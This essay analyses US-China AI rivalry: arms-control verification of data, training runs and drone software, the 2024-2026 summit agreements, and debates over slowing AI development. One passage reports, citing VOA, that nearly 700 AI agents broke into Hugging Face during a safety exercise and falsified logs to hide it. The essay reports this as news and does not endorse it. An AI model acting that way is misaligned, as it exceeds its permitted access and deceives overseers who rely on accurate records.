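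Peaceful AI is also harder to separate from military AI than nuclear power is from nuclear weapons. A model that helps engineers design aircraft parts may also help them design missiles. The safest things to share are probably those that reduce danger without adding much capability. During the Cold War, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing safety knowledge in this way would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race. It adds that if one state found a way to keep advanced AI under control and published the method, others would probably adopt it.

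But a rival has little reason to accept limits in exchange for a safety method it would receive anyway. Offering China an older American model wouldn't gain much either, because Chinese companies can often match one within months and publish good models of their own. Exclusive data might be worth more. For example, the United States could offer China access to medical or scientific records in return for limits on some military uses of AI.

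If the United States gave China a copy of its data, it could not take the data back if China broke its promise. If it instead gave China access inside a secure system, as Ukraine offers Britain, it could cut China off for cheating, though China would keep the models it had already trained. Advanced chips would be the most attractive offer to China but also the most dangerous for the United States, because the same chips can train and run almost any kind of AI.

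Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published a proposal for a joint US-Chinese laboratory. The two countries could share the benefits as well as the research, which would reduce each side's fear that the other would win alone. Their scientists would also learn something about how advanced the other country was. But each government would have a reason to keep its best people and data at home. If both countries used the laboratory for their second-best work, it would do little to prevent a race, and it might speed up a secret national project by training that project's staff. A joint laboratory therefore looks more promising for safety research, where neither side loses much if the other copies the results.

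### How could a leader show restraint?

A leading state may sincerely intend not to abuse its advantage and still have trouble convincing others of this. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this problem for the United States. They use "restraint" narrowly, to mean that the country would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They worry mainly that a frightened rival might attack before the United States gained that power. They are unsure whether AI could ever give a state such dominance, but fear of it could be dangerous either way.

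Two difficulties make ordinary promises unconvincing. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with far greater power. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's leaders or their aims may change, so a sincere promise by one president might not bind the next.

Diplomats often make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest go through four kinds of cost:

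| Kind of cost | How it works | Weakness if AI brings overwhelming power |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state suffers later if it breaks a public promise | Damage to its reputation may seem trivial beside the gain |
| Sunk cost | The state pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an attack while it prepares |
| Installment cost | The state is bound to pay later, whatever it does | An aggressive state would again be willing to pay |
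| Reducible cost | The state pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its promise | The sum must exceed everything it could gain by cheating |

Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 30 to a state with peaceful aims and 130 to an aggressive one, which also hopes to gain 100 by dominating its rival. Spending 20 on a peaceful gesture would not reveal a state's aims, since both kinds of state would do it. A deposit that the state loses if it attacks would be more informative. It would have to be worth more than 100, keep its value in an economy that AI might have changed completely, and be held by somebody outside the state's control. Patell and Guest consider this kind of cost among the more promising, but admit that it has little precedent.

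A state could instead try to make the threatening action impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or that refuses to help dominate another country, whoever gives the order. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. The guarantee would also have to cover every later model that the AI helped build, and inventions that were useful in war even without the AI. A rival would also need to verify that no secret model existed without these restrictions.

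Some weaker measures could be taken sooner. American companies already publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. The government could make such rules difficult to remove. Regular talks would help with the type shift problem by giving a rival current evidence about American aims. Private companies would need to be part of the effort, because a rival may not distinguish them from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a company laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

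Such measures may reassure a rival that is unsure whether the United States will gain overwhelming power or wants to use it against others, but they are too weak to reassure one that is certain of both. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 percent chance that such dominance is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 40 percent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The overall danger they see is 10 percent. If American measures lowered only the last figure, from 40 to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 5 percent. If Chinese leaders would risk a war only to avoid a danger above 8 percent, this modest change in their view of American intentions would be enough to prevent one.

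## Can limits on data and deployed software be checked?

Rival states could check a limit on very large training runs reasonably well, but they have no reliable way to check limits on secret datasets or on what deployed software is allowed to do. More inspection would not fully solve this, because an inspector who studies a drone's software closely enough to confirm that it obeys an agreement may also learn how to defeat the drone.

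### Why states turn inspectors away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy. Such inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why arms control agreements are rare. Both sides should prefer an agreement to an arms race, since it would leave them in the same position for less money.

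In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it and rewards it for holding back. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first state keeps its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ (lambda) is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) is the chance that the other state detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to get them. A state that cheats loses the reward if the other state detects the effort or if the effort succeeds, since success reveals the new weapons.

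Suppose S is 30, G is 100 and k is 1 (the numbers are invented). The detection needed to deter cheating rises steeply with the speed of arming:

| Chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 30% | 95% |

If spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, the states don't need inspectors. Otherwise, the state that might arm has to let inspectors in. But inspections may reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough openness to deter cheating.

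Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain objected to inspection, partly because it would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of the navy described the country's depleted stocks.

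The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

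Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and hostility and domestic politics also affected them. But the internal records they cite show officials worrying about this trade-off. Agreements with formal checks are rare. Outside the nuclear field, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major ones since the Second World War, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe.

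### Two tests for a technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In their account, it depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which they call distinguishability, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, they will see many unrelated secrets when they do.

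Nuclear technology fails the first test, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is fairly isolated, so an inspector in a reactor learns little about the country's tanks, and many states have accepted intrusive inspections. Spacecraft have failed both tests since about 1970. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and satellites now serve both armies and businesses. Washington and Moscow tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, without success.

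Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into 29 historical cases, because some technologies changed over time. Five cases failed both tests, and only one of them, biotechnology, produced an agreement, which has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall into the same "dead zone". Five cases are a small sample, however, and a treaty would limit particular things, not AI as a whole. The tests give different answers for different limits:

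| What an agreement might limit | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | What else might inspectors learn? | Prospects for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Not without seeing the files, and not always then | Sensors, tactics and gaps in what a state has recorded | Very poor |
| Large training runs | No, but they can see the data centres | Research methods, secret projects and spare computing power | Fair, if the limit covers all large runs |
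| Numbers of machines | Yes for warships, often not for small drones | Factory methods and military bases | Good for large, distinctive machines |
| What deployed software may do | No, it can change with no outward sign | How a weapon finds its target and how to fool it | Very poor |

A limit on all large training runs avoids the first test, because inspectors don't have to work out what a run is for. But it also stops civilian projects, which is a serious drawback for a technology with so many peaceful uses. The same method would be hard to apply to drones, because few governments would restrict every farmer's and photographer's drone to restrict an army's. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone too.

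### Why exclusive data is the hardest case

Nobody can measure the size of a dataset from outside. If each frame is 200 kilobytes, the 5 million labelled frames in Ukraine's Avengers collection would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what is on its disks, and a state could keep its most valuable recordings elsewhere.

Copying data also leaves no trace in the original. If China and the United States agreed to destroy their recordings of each other's submarines, inspectors could watch technicians wipe the disks but couldn't know whether someone had already copied them. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that a dataset is the one a state declared, but not that the state has no others. Any model already trained on the recordings would also still contain much of what it had learned from them.

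Inspection would give away what made the data valuable. An American officer who looked through China's submarine recordings would learn which American submarines China had heard, and perhaps at what range. The U.S. Navy could act on the officer's description even without a copy of the recordings.

One possible remedy would work like the missile treaty's sensor. A program that both states trusted could search a dataset inside its owner's building and report only whether it found anything forbidden. The states would have to agree on what counted as forbidden, though, and the owner could still leave forbidden files out of the search. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for privacy-preserving agreements on which model weights, code, training data and logs the parties would share. This is still a research programme and has not yet produced a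 working method.

It may be more practical to check data when a developer uses it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed proposals for an AI treaty, would require a developer to show inspectors all of its training data before a medium-sized training run. The inspectors would work under supervision, a log would record what they opened, and they couldn't take any of the data away.

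This check would miss many military datasets because the draft requires it only for training runs of more than 10^22 arithmetic operations. Suppose an army trains a detector with 100 million weights on 5 million pictures, divides each picture into 200 pieces and passes through the collection 100 times. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each piece of data, this takes 6 × 10^19 operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. The threshold may still suit the draft's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence, but such a rule would exempt the small, specialised models for which exclusive military data is often most useful.

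### Breakout by software update

Suppose a treaty allows attack drones only if a person approves every strike. Inspectors examine 100,000 drones and find that all comply. But the army has already written and tested another version of the software in a secret laboratory, and it can send it to the drones at any time. After the update, the drones would look the same but choose their own targets.

In a breakout by update, inspectors who visit the force can see only the installation. Updating 100,000 drones takes 20 days if the army can update 5,000 a day, but only two days if it can update 50,000 a day. Inspectors who check the software every 30 days have about a 67 percent chance of arriving during the 20-day installation, but only about a 7 percent chance of arriving during the two-day one.

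Warning time therefore depends on how fast a state can deploy software. Slow security approvals, incompatible machines and poor connections delay an army's updates and give its rivals more time to notice a violation. An army that fixes these problems becomes harder to trust, even if it does not intend to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, faster deployment raises λ, which increases the amount of monitoring a rival will demand.

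One solution is to make breaking the limit require new hardware as well as new software. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for data centres. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so slow cables would let a data centre run existing models but not train large new ones. To cheat, a state would have to replace the cables, and inspectors are more likely to notice that than a change in software.

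This is harder with weapons. The camera and chip that help a drone avoid trees can also help it choose a target, so removing them would make the drone worse at permitted tasks. The states could instead install a lock that blocks software updates unless both governments approve them. But an army is unlikely to let its enemy delay urgent repairs to its weapons, especially during a war.

### What the 2025 draft agreement would check

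Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoid many of these problems by concentrating on chips. They want to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they fear it could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of the number used to train China's DeepSeek-V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

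To enforce this, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. At each facility, they could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

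*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection visits to data centres as currently feasible, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for both sides to check later. The device would not reveal undeclared clusters.

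Hidden clusters of chips are the main weakness in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals on whether inspectors could control declared chips, track new ones and find hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get tighter. Tracking new chips is easier because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need.

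Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. This 10,000-H100 threshold is about 600 times the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unmonitored. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

Epoch AI's public search located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Intelligence agencies could probably do better, and police could use sales records and informants to find small clusters. But police are useful only if their government wants to find the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that proving a government wasn't hiding some itself would be a significant challenge.

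The draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews and surprise inspections to find what satellites can't detect. Whistleblowers and interviews are probably less effective in a police state than in a country with a free press, so American cheating could be easier to expose than Chinese cheating under the same rules. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

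### When better monitoring means better spying

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Each would get some warning of what the other was building. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks both countries might accept this if neither expected a small lead to last.

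Even under this bargain, records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, how reliable its chips were and how quickly the country could mobilise more computing power in a crisis. An analyst could combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption to estimate when the next model would be ready. A rival could also store the records and analyse them again a few years later with better AI.

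Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears spying hands over less data. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up the loop, because better tools for detecting a forbidden training run also extract more secrets from the same records. Even if both states hand over the same kind of records, the one with better AI is therefore likely to learn more from them.

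Daley's main proposed remedy is "filterability". The monitoring equipment would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what the equipment had collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. The missile treaty's sensor is an encouraging precedent, although it only had to distinguish one type of missile from others.

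Better equipment also can't settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified. Daley recommends that the two sides in an AI agreement test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden, so that they at least start from the same evidence.

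Inspectors could also discover a forbidden run too late to prevent a breakout, after the developer has finished the model and copied it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, with consequences that both sides have agreed on in advance.

### What a computing limit leaves untouched

A limit on computing power doesn't stop developers from getting more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, today's limits would soon be much too loose:

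| Years from now | Operations needed to match a run of 10^24 today | Chips needed to match 16 H100s today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |

After three years, inspectors would have to track individual chips. Progress may also come in jumps. The same research estimates that one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

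This is why the draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions, including interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies and AI programs that search a company's code for forbidden methods. Chip monitoring alone would miss much of this research. About half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips, and the draft would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored.

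Scher sees two reasons for hope. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need big clusters to find out which are worth using. The people able to advance the best models also probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough for governments to watch. But watching them will help less as AI takes over more of the research, because a state can copy and hide an AI system far more easily than a human researcher.

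A developer with cleaner or rarer data can also train a stronger model within the same computing limit, and inspectors who only count operations won't notice. Scher's list includes reviewing training data for forbidden improvements, but this would require a state to open its exclusive data to inspectors.

A training limit also doesn't restrict wider deployment. A state could put a model it trained before the agreement into a million more drones without any new training. It could also give an existing model more computing power for each answer, which can add new abilities. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether chips are training a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. A training limit would therefore restrain the United States where it is strongest, while leaving China free to put existing models into the machines its factories produce.

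### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Traditional arms control counts weapons and caps their number. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that this can't work for AI because the same model can write a legal brief and then fraudulent emails with "no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to cheat on an agreement while American courts enforce it at home. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

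They are largely right about datasets and deployed software. Large training runs are easier to check because a developer needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house the chips. Daley points out that such a run can produce evidence before the model is finished, which gives the other side a chance to respond. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating not worth the risk.

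Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They concede that enforcement is poor and mention three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. An embargo can slow a rival even if some chips get through. Evasion matters more under a treaty, because a few thousand hidden H100s could complete a banned run within days.

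For deployed software, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to limit behaviour than capability. For example, two governments could agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids without having to show each other their code. But they would discover a violation only after the damage was done, and they might not be sure who was responsible for a cyberattack.

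## How have these asymmetries shaped what the United States and China have agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to talk regularly about AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans in charge of the gravest military decisions. They have not agreed to limit data, training or deployment. America's lead in AI models is one reason, as President Trump has said. China's surveillance data and its huge supply of machines hardly appear in public accounts of the talks, but they have an indirect effect by making some Americans doubt that their country is ahead.

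### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording comes from the White House statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never made such a statement before.

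The promise probably required neither country to give up much, since there is no sign that either wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war. Both remained free to use AI for early warning or for advising leaders in a crisis, which could influence a decision to launch. At the same meeting Xi criticised American export controls on advanced chips, while Biden's team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep them. The two leaders could agree about nuclear weapons without settling their dispute over chips, the main source of America's advantage in AI.

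The next agreement took almost two years. By then the Trump administration was calling all AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that researchers reserve for AI far beyond human ability. On the day he welcomed Xi to the White House in September 2026, Trump wrote that he and China both wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

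By the end of the visit, the two governments had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports both steps. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept using "AI". More importantly, Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

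Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel could work, both governments would have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree which ones to pass on. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. VOA cites a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and then falsified logs to hide what they had done.

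China's commerce ministry counted a session within September's trade talks as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The next session was due in November, but by early December neither government seems to have announced that it had taken place.

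Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should take part in any military decision AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

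The two versions would affect an army with many cheap weapons very differently. If humans must take part in every decision, no drone is allowed to choose its own target. If a human only has to approve the operation, a general could approve one and then send 100,000 drones that choose their own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

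No written statement from the meeting includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

| Agreement | What both sides accepted | What it leaves open |
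|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning, crisis advice and all other weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and everything either side builds |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (American account) | Humans take part in major military decisions | What counts as major, and how much a human must decide |

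These are political commitments with no penalty for breaking them. The United States also kept working to preserve its lead. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that the understanding would not affect competition over AI.

Military contacts have grown since the summer. Officials met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing announced in September, was still unfinished in early December, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

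### How much could America slow down?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), twelve days before the Washington summit. He had become convinced that work on preventing risks could no longer keep up with AI's abilities. But he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American companies gave up more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

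Suppose China keeps advancing at America's present full speed, while America slows to a fraction s of that speed. A lead of L months then disappears after

time to parity = L / (1 − s)

The table gives the results for leads of three to nine months, the range of most estimates, and for a lead of twelve.

| American lead | America slows to 75% of full speed | America slows to 50% | America stops |
|---|---|---|---|
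| 3 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |

A moderate slowdown could last much longer than a complete stop. These figures may also be too pessimistic, because if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might slow down too.

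The delays in Amodei's later proposals are shorter than most estimates of the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has also delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks. If American progress stopped during each wait, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

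Amodei also wants to make the lead as large as possible, partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. He accepts that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. These aims conflict, because the restrictions that give America time to slow down also give China a reason not to cooperate. A large lead might make the conflict tolerable for a while, but America can't rely on it to slow down for longer than the lead lasts.

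Trump has rejected even a limited slowdown. He told reporters after the September summit that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year, perhaps two. He added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." If his estimate of the lead is right, the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei's argument requires.

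The administration thinks second place in the race may be worth very little. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in November that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump also said at the time that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, and that he would support them unless they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". This position was softer than in September, but it still prioritized preserving the lead.

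### Why Beijing rejected the slowdown

Beijing criticized Amodei's proposal, although it would have slowed China's strongest competitors. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused him of fearmongering. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook" because it combined a slowdown with measures to contain China, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

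*China Daily*, another state newspaper, wrote that Amodei and the American executives who backed him wanted "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared their proposal to a club that had written its rules before inviting anyone. But the newspaper also supported cooperation on risks neither country could manage alone, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports.

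Lizzi Lee of the US-based Asia Society asked, speaking to WYSO, what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with the safety of the most advanced AI while denying it the chips to build such AI. A Chinese official who agreed on those terms to a shared limit on the pace of AI development might be accepting that China would stay behind the United States permanently. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, says China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*).

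Some Chinese researchers distrust the American companies as much as the American government. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post in September that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and that he especially feared Anthropic controlling it. He also felt trapped in the race, because other companies would make his job obsolete even if he slowed down. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* found that most online comments in China supported him. This is evidence of opinion in the industry and doesn't show how Beijing negotiates.

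Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, offer a simpler explanation of China's diplomacy, claiming that China wants limits on AI because it is behind. China does have that incentive, since a common limit holds back the leader more. Xi has also repeatedly called for human control of AI, and China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing it (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In the UN, many countries without leading AI companies would have a say over American companies.

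Beijing's response in September fits this theory badly, because a country that mainly wanted to hold back a stronger rival might have welcomed a call by that rival's own companies to slow down. Beijing may have rejected the call because it came with chip restrictions, in which case China does want limits, but only ones that let it catch up. Its support for dialogue could also reflect real fear of accidents. Trump has described China's motives in opposite ways. Before the summit he wrote that China, like him, wanted to leave AI alone, and two days later he told reporters that it wanted to stop America's progress.

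### Would any lead be enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead America would need before it could slow down. Several had told Qian that stricter chip controls would make a slowdown easier to accept, but none had a clear answer. In an essay for ChinaTalk in December 2026, Qian argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down, because no measured lead feels large enough.

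The reason is what Qian calls the "but China" bundle. Tests of general ability show Chinese models months behind, but people point to something China has more of, such as data, electricity or factories, and suspect that it will soon close the gap or already outweighs the American lead. Qian thinks many of these fears arise because people read policy documents about what the Chinese government hopes to achieve as descriptions of what already exists.

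The reaction to Kimi K3 in July supports Qian, because a single release changed people's view of the race more than the later evidence justified. Americans in the industry had thought their lead was growing, but Moonshot AI's new model left them "a little bit afraid", as Aqib Zakaria put it in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. The model later trailed American models in cyberattack tests and slipped in the rankings.

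Trump has refused to slow down although he believes the United States is one to two years ahead. His refusal also seems to support Qian, but it doesn't show whether a larger lead would reassure a president who feared AI. Trump has called AI "almost completely good", and someone who sees little danger has no reason to slow down, however large the lead.

There are also good reasons to want a margin, since public tests don't cover unreleased models and a rival might steal weights or make a sudden discovery. If officials believe the lead is six months but could be wrong by three months in either direction, they might sensibly plan to give up no more than three months of progress. This uncertainty is a reason for a shorter slowdown, but it would have to be much greater to justify no slowdown at all. Officials could test Qian's claim on themselves by choosing a measure of the lead and a threshold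 now, before the next Chinese release, and committing to slow down if the lead exceeds that threshold.

### Are the fears about data and scale justified?

Qian argues that fears of a Chinese data advantage are misplaced, and the argument is strong for frontier language models. American and Chinese laboratories mostly pre-train their models on the same web, only about 1.1 percent of which is in Chinese. WeChat and other large Chinese platforms block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with one another.

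Qian adds that pre-training uses a shrinking share of computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing will fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share for later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, will rise from about 5 to 55 percent.

These shares don't prove that pre-training data has lost its value. If the two companies' total computing power grew tenfold in that time, pre-training would use slightly more computing power than before, despite its smaller share (7 percent of 10 is 0.7, compared with 0.67). OpenAI's pre-training has also improved unusually fast in 2026. More importantly, later training needs specialised examples and tasks, which a government can't get just by collecting more records. Qian reports that China's industry for producing them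 is still young and that Chinese laboratories continue to buy such data.

Beijing is trying to change this. At a press conference in early December, officials said that the national data authority had supported 106 industry groups in building high-quality datasets and selected 140 pilot organisations. A data-labelling network covers seven pilot cities and 32 others, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The programme is serious, but these figures don't measure how good the data is or whether any model improved because of it, so they can't yet justify the fear that China is about to catch up.

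The fear is better founded for narrower systems. Police footage helped Chinese facial-recognition firms, and China's recordings of American ships might help its navy. A slowdown at the frontier would neither stop China from using such data nor give it more. The slowdown could matter only if the United States relied on better general models to make up for the data it lacked.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Some people expect this to win China the AI race, but Qian argues that China doesn't have enough advanced chips and memory to use the extra power for AI.

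Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person than America, but this is a weaker argument. A data centre needs spare power in one place, and population size doesn't determine whether that power is available. Electricity could become an advantage for China if a slowdown lasted long enough for it to build many more chip factories. In a slowdown of months, China's shortage of chips would matter much more.

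The hardest fear to dismiss is that a slowdown would take away America's only advantage, building the best models, while leaving China its strength in putting AI to use. China does have many more industrial robots than America and can make far more small drones. Chinese officials said in December that over 30 percent of the country's large industrial companies were using AI under a programme that began in late 2025. They also counted more than 400 models of humanoid robot.

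Like other adoption counts, these figures don't measure benefit, and 400 types of robot may include many that nobody buys. The argument also has a gap, because a pause in training wouldn't stop American companies or the US military from putting existing models to wider use. They might even do it better if the models didn't change every few months. The fear is most reasonable in a military contest where America counts on better software to offset China's greater number of machines. A long pause would then weaken America's software advantage while China's factories kept running.

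### Does America's lead explain the outcome?

The American lead directly explains why Trump did not open up American AI to China. He gave it as his reason and had no obvious need to invent one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. China might have accepted worse terms if it were much weaker, or had more to offer in return if it were stronger.

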